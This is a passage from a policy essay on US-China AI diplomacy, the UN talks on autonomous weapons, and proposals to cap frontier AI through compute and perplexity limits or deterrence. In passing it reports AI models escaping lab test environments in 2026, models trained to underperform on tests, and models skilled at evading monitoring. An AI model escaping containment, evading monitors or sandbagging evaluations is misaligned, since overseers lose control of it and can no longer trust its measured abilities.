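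By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 agreement, and in December of that year prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies in several countries. China denied the accusations. Stokes and Remler count the agreement among the commitments that Beijing has kept poorly. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the pledges on military AI lack three advantages that the 2015 agreement had. It defined a forbidden act fairly clearly, victims could sometimes detect violations, and the United States had shown that it might punish them.

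### From Woodside to South Korea

In November 2023 Xi and President Biden met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to reopen military channels that China had cut in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

China also left an American crisis call unanswered in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The incident suggests a channel may fail when it is most needed. However, an analyst named Zhao, interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), says China usually favours private, direct contact when it is worried about escalation. If so, the unanswered call may mean Beijing was not very worried about the balloon.

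Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

The main result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but it had no definitions, inspections or penalties. It also required little new from Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. But China now shared that position. According to Stokes and Remler, getting that far took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

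When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. Stokes and Remler report that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no talks had followed by the time they wrote.

### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that Trump mentioned "guardrails". Preventing clashes between the two countries' armed forces is a separate problem.

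The next talks were in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump, meanwhile, told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

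Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, then produced written commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains nearly the same commitments but uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI".

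Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be or what each government would have to report. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

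Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving either country's AI models. That description fits a model escaping from a laboratory's test environment, as several did in 2026, better than an accident with a drone boat. The two countries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces "as soon as possible". A collision near Taiwan would probably fall under that memorandum, but it is unclear from the published texts whether the memorandum will cover autonomous weapons. An incident could therefore fall under neither channel, or an officer could lose minutes deciding which to use.

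ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military talks as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. That would be valuable because the Geneva talks did not survive a change of president. But this would work only if officials met regularly, and the AI dialogue had barely begun.

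### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The claim that they agreed on human control of military AI comes mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the interview. Under one, people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Under the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

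These are very different rules. The first would apply to a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, a weapon American policy allows. The second would permit that gun, and probably also a drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered an offensive. Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major" or what a person must do to be "involved".

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's recommendation, whereas it reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations. China may have accepted what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise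 it, but the account does not confirm this.

Neither government seems to have published the military agreement in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises their differences and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments at least published in similar words. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the military agreement in writing.

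### What the pledges are worth

Critics say that these pledges require no sacrifice, leave key terms undefined and cannot be verified. The record so far largely supports the critics. Biden and Xi gave up no known weapon in 2024, and nobody outside the two governments can see whether software is only advising a nuclear commander or effectively making the decision. This fits Colin Gray's view that enemies can agree only on limits that do not restrict them much.

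A pledge can still be useful if neither side wants to break it. An officer who proposed automatic nuclear retaliation would have to explain why the president's public promise no longer applied. A shared statement also gives diplomats an agreed starting point for discussing harder cases. These benefits are plausible, but there is no public evidence that the 2024 statement has changed either country's plans. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of the danger itself. If neither country would ever let AI launch nuclear weapons, the pledge prevents very little.

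A pledge to keep humans in control also does little to stop AI from giving them bad advice. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to nuclear war by reinforcing leaders' blind spots and overwhelming them with information in a crisis. An incident in the spring of 2026 suggests how this could happen. According to a CNN report recounted by Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

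People were involved throughout, so the incident would not have broken either version of the agreement Bessent described. A rule requiring officers to check a model's output against the original intelligence would have been more relevant. A hotline might have helped too, but American commanders would have had little reason to believe a Chinese denial.

Hotlines have another weakness when the incident begins inside a private company. Al-Sayed points out that the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons they reported on, whereas companies develop the most capable AI. Some of the 2026 break-ins by AI models became public only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. The American government cannot promptly warn China about an incident it has not heard about. Al-Sayed therefore considers a hotline pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable.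 But a hotline could still be useful for military accidents without such regulation, because armed forces usually know about accidents involving their own equipment.

Some opponents worry more about the talks than about the pledges. Stokes and Remler expect them to say that diplomacy encourages accommodation with Beijing and that any agreement would restrict the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler reply that talks also let Washington deliver warnings, and that the United States can negotiate confidently because it already has a policy on military AI, and 54 other countries support an international version of it. The second reply is weaker now that Hegseth's memorandum gives a new board broad power to waive the Pentagon's own rules, because Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask how long the American policy will last.

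Rules for encounters at sea avoid many of these problems. Violations would be visible and would not leave the other side defenceless. Neither country would have to reveal its software or build fewer boats. Yet the leaders have so far made broad statements about human control. They have left such rules to a military memorandum that they have promised but not yet concluded.

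## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Many governments do not want human control of weapons to depend on an understanding between two presidents. According to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also wants one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

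### The legal and moral arguments

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Supporters of a treaty think only people can make these judgements. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a valley for tanks, and 40 minutes later it finds one parked beside a bus. Recognising the tank is a technical task, but whether destroying it justifies killing the passengers depends on what the tank is doing and how much the valley matters. The officer did not consider the possibility of a bus when sending the drone.

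Supporters also worry about who would be held responsible for a mistake. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind. An officer who used an approved drone as he was trained to may not have one if the drone attacks an ambulance for reasons nobody foresaw. Opponents can reply that his government would still be responsible, as it would for a missile that veers off course. The comparison is fair for rare faults, but less so for a weapon that normally chooses targets its operator has not seen.

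Hinds calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm "a moral red line" and says better technology cannot fix the problem. Those who accept this view must oppose a weapon that makes these decisions even if it kills fewer civilians than frightened young soldiers would. People who care mainly about the number of deaths will disagree. The argument applies much less to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, so Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to regulate others.

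### Acting before the weapons spread

Supporters want rules soon because armed forces resist giving up weapons they have already bought and trained with. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that can choose their own targets have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that criminals and armed groups could buy or build such weapons.

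History only partly supports the claim that rules must come before a weapon is in wide use. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them widely, but they also banned landmines, which armies had laid for decades. A weapon is also harder to define while its abilities are still changing. A treaty on autonomy would not address all the harm that drones do. NPR reports a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but people controlled those drones.

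### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most supporters favour a "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about what to ban. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. It also recommends limiting what all other autonomous weapons can target, and where and for how long they can be used. A more cautious version would ban only weapons that cannot be used lawfully under existing law.

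The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), is closer to the cautious version. The group works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening, even if a person chose the type of target beforehand.

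| Subject | Content of the December 2025 draft | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, cannot comply with the laws of war, or have effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require | "Prohibited" |
| Production and transfer | No making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | "Shall" |
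| Human judgement and control | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, no significant changes to the mission without a person, and a way to disable the weapon | "Should" |
| Testing and training | Legal reviews, realistic tests, trained operators, and steps against biased data and excessive trust in machines | "Should" |
| Accountability | People remain responsible, and states investigate possible violations | "Must" |

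Under this draft, the officer in the earlier example could still send out his drone, and nobody would have to approve each strike. He might let it search five square kilometres for an hour and attack no more than two tanks. It should not be able to learn in flight to attack lorries as well. If jamming cut its radio link, a timer that disabled the drone could meet the requirement for a way to stop it.

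The outright bans add little, because using an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal. Most of the new content is in the detailed measures for human control, but these are only measures that states "should" adopt. One would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out attacks on soldiers, but Stop Killer Robots complains that governments have not dealt with weapons that target people.

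The draft also leaves out decision-support systems, because a person intervenes before the strike. Stop Killer Robots cites reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but a treaty like this would not cover software that only suggested the targets.

The expert group adopted a later version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Magnus Løvold, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), blames American and Russian representatives for weakening the text. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. But Turkey called the text "a significant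 achievement", according to another United Nations transcript. The United States, Russia and China all accepted it, though not all three had accepted the stronger versions.

### The General Assembly vote

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China did not vote against it, but it is unclear whether it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

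The American position has hardened since 2023, when the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained. Other states kept supporting the resolutions as the wording became stronger. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

These resolutions are not legally binding. An "instrument" could also be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the 163 votes for the resolution cannot be counted as support for a treaty. Around the middle of the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots published a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's count is probably the best guide to support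 at the conference, though it comes from campaigners.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. It has five protocols, the latest from 2003. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do after the expert group's mandate ended.

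Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed spending five years discussing voluntary guidelines, NPR reports.

| | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
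| Seven countries | Negotiate a protocol | 2027 |
| Schialer | Negotiate a protocol | 2028 |
| United States | Discuss voluntary guidelines | Five years |
| Mandate adopted | "Elaborate" an instrument, binding or not | 2028 |

The first dispute was over speaking rights, not weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, seeking to restrict when observer organisations could speak. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) explains that Russia's main target was the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without agreed agendas because of the same dispute.

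Most states initially backed Schialer's plan. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

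Supporters made further concessions on Friday night. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both phrases had been removed by 3:30, and the conference adopted the weaker version before five.

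The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument and, according to Jurist, will then recommend whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### What the United States, Russia and China wanted

At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form this should take. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions, which is consistent with its objection to the word "negotiate" in November.

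Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Both accounts can be right, since the United States opposed a treaty throughout and helped to weaken the plan during the week, but it was Russia that rejected the last compromise. That compromise was not a mandate for a treaty, and Løvold mentions no American objection to it.

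Bot Mutiny reports that the American delegation said Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week, but that the delegation remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It was therefore citing an unpublished understanding between the two governments as a substitute for rules that 128 countries could read.

China was more accommodating. In September it told the United Nations meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. The Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China may have risked little by taking this position, since Russia was likely to refuse and China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon very narrowly.

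The positions of some American allies are harder to establish. Bot Mutiny describes European and NATO states as open to a protocol, but also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that resisted a new law. Britain's statement in September asked for a way forward with "broad support" and did not call for a treaty.

### How the consensus rule gives each state a veto

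Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. This gives an advantage to whichever state minds failure least. In November, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions because they preferred a weak mandate to none. Russia seemed willing to accept having no mandate, so it had little reason to concede anything.

Russia had something to lose if the talks collapsed, because the majority might have moved them elsewhere. It told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in another forum would be "counterproductive". A state that opposes new rules probably benefits most from a CCW process that continues without producing any. If so, the strongest bargaining tool for supporters of new rules is a believable threat to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere.

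They could also seek a new protocol within the CCW. Under Article 8, any party can propose a conference to negotiate one, and the conference goes ahead if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and says 66 parties have already declared themselves ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. But some of those parties may not want to confront Washington and Moscow. Opponents could also demand a veto at the conference, because Article 8 requires states to adopt protocols the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus in 1980.

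The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines. In 1996, talks under the CCW tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that ban, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare a parallel process for autonomous weapons.

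### Voluntary declarations

The United States has preferred voluntary rules for years. In February 2023 it announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised version that November. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW draft leaves out. Governments that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, thorough testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The revision dropped the first version's call for human control over nuclear weapons.

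Nobody checks whether governments keep these promises. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, which suggests that the promises may do little to restrain a government that changes its mind. But a treaty might not have done better, since the United States probably would not have ratified one.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which has also produced voluntary documents.

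| Summit | Document | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The 2023 document was a general call for responsible use. The next two were more specific, and each lost the support of one of the two countries that mattered most. The Seoul text mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the text, but Xi affirmed the same principle when he met Biden in Lima two months later. China may therefore have objected more to the forum or to other parts of the document than to that principle. The 2026 summit undermines the argument that non-binding rules can at least keep the major powers involved.

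### A treaty without the leading militaries

The main objection to a treaty written outside the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel would probably stay out. It would then bind countries such as Austria and New Zealand, which are unlikely to fight a war with swarms of autonomous drones. It could also do harm if it restrained American allies but not China.

Stop Killer Robots replies that countries which value international law should go ahead without the others. A treaty could set a standard for judging even the countries that reject it. It could also make the weapons harder to buy and create problems for an American commander whose allies are forbidden to use them.

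The landmine treaty gives some support to both sides. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. That restraint began before the treaty, so the treaty can't fully explain it. Russia, which also stayed out, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. The norm against mines worked best while the countries that accepted it felt safe, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

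Autonomous weapons would be harder to restrict by treaty than landmines. Landmines were never central to how the United States or China planned to fight each other, whereas both now expect to rely heavily on drones and AI. A mine in the ground is also plain evidence of a violation, but inspectors could struggle to tell whether a drone or a person chose a target.

A treaty without the United States and China would therefore do little to slow their competition directly. It could do more to keep autonomous weapons from criminals and armed groups, the danger Hehir describes, because that depends on export rules and policing in many countries, most of which don't have leading militaries. China's absence would still matter, since its firms make most of the world's small drones.

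## The case for limiting the most capable AI itself

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict frontier models, which some analysts think will matter far more than drones. They expect superintelligence to design weapons, break into networks and run influence campaigns better than any human staff could. A country that had it alone might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to get what it wants across every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If these analysts are right, rules on weapons would not address the danger. A model that a company trains to write software can also look for flaws in an enemy's air defences, and no weapons treaty would cover it.

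Patell and Guest themselves doubt that such an advantage is possible. To gain it, a country would have to reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which means finding or intercepting almost every missile its rival could fire. But the case for limits doesn't depend on the advantage being possible. A country that feared its rival would gain it could still start a preventive war, and people could lose control of superintelligence whichever country built it.

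### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and would be the first members of its governing council.

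The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes an H100 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
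| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than four years |

The limit on computing power kept together outside a monitored site would be the equivalent of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 would have been just within that limit. Someone cheating with that many chips could break the lower threshold in two weeks but would need years to reach the upper one.

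The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each took four or five times as many operations to train as it allows. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The treaty would stop the Pentagon and the PLA from getting better general-purpose models, though they and everyone else could keep using existing ones. The draft also allows AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars. Much military AI would probably be allowed too, since a program that recognises submarines by their sound needs far less training than a frontier model.

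To check these limits, governments would have to find the chips and see what their owners do with them. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, so the United States and China might have to let each other's officials into data centres that serve their armed forces.

Limits on chips would gradually fail if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen 81-fold, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², and sixteen H100s could train it in less than three weeks. A single discovery can also match years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

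The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think a ban could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use spies. But the ban would have to cover ideas that a few people can develop on a whiteboard, so it is the hardest part of the plan to enforce.

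The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that broke the rules or refused to join. If those failed, its members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. This might work against a small country. But if China or the United States openly left the agreement, the other could do little except leave as well or risk a war. A country that left could also start training quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues note that decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more of warning, but they chose not to require it, to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

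Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that authoritarian governments might abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as intolerable. Many researchers put the danger lower. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. But even a 2 per cent chance would be far higher than regulators accept from a nuclear power station.

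### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, a year after the MIRI draft, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their company is trying to build superintelligence, and they still consider it "imperative" to build smarter AI, so they want to control the pace of progress rather than halt it.

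*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a scheme in which AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds for how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

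Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty every time, its perplexity is 20, the same as if it were guessing at random among twenty words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called "loss", which is also lower for better models. A limit would forbid companies from training models with a loss below an agreed level.

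Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a few days earlier and published the company's own results. He accepts that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The proposal has large gaps. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. An agreement among American companies would also not bind Chinese ones, which could keep advancing until they reached the same level. Altman has asked for more than a company pledge, telling the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and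 Pachocki favour an international body that could slow frontier development. Such a body would need an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which does not yet exist.

### Why the yardstick is easy to game

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

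Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. The figures below for OpenAI's models, from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), show how much this omission can matter. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

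| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Companies could also cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could worsen a model's loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be excellent at mathematics or hacking.

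Anyone would notice that trick. A subtler one, such as changing how the model splits words into pieces, would be harder to tell from a normal design choice. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training programs and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. A company might accept this from an auditor it trusted. OpenAI seems much less likely to accept it from China's government, or DeepSeek from the American government.

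Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with equal perplexity, abilities still improved about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent, so a limit might at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and a limit could slow progress less than estimated if companies moved all their effort into the methods it left free.

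Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a start, but they worry about cheating and about companies continuing to discover better training methods that they aren't allowed to use. If the limit then collapsed, companies could start using those methods, and AI could improve suddenly. Spies could also steal the unused methods, so an American company might obey the limit while its discoveries helped a Chinese competitor overtake it.

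Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's abilities once all its training is finished, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place independent auditors inside the companies. These measures reflect the danger more directly than loss does, but a company could cheat on some of them too, for example by training a model to do badly on tests.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. This supports MIRI's argument that limits on computing power must be paired with limits on research. It also suggests that one country could badly misjudge the other's progress by counting its chips.

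### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that expects its rival to cheat on any agreement could instead threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang paid for the advertisement about winning the "AI war", but all three warn against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

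They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If China learned that an American company was about to hand over its research to thousands of copies of an AI model, each able to improve the next version, Chinese leaders might fear that the United States would soon be too far ahead to resist. They could recruit an employee to quietly corrupt the training run, or have hackers do it. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it. American leaders who expected this would see little point in starting the project. China would face the same threat from the United States.

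The trigger is therefore a project that could give one country control over the others, not the ordinary use of AI in business or the armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors are especially concerned about "intelligence recursion", in which AI improves AI with little human involvement. To keep the threat from causing a war, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond to such projects, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections.

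MAIM has advantages over a treaty, since no parliament has to ratify it and neither side has to trust the other. Sabotaging a training run is also easier than building a superintelligence, so a country with worse chips could still restrain the leader. *Against racing to AGI* says MAIM also has an advantage over racing, because mutual threats would slow both countries down instead of speeding them up.

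### Red lines, hidden data centres and early strikes

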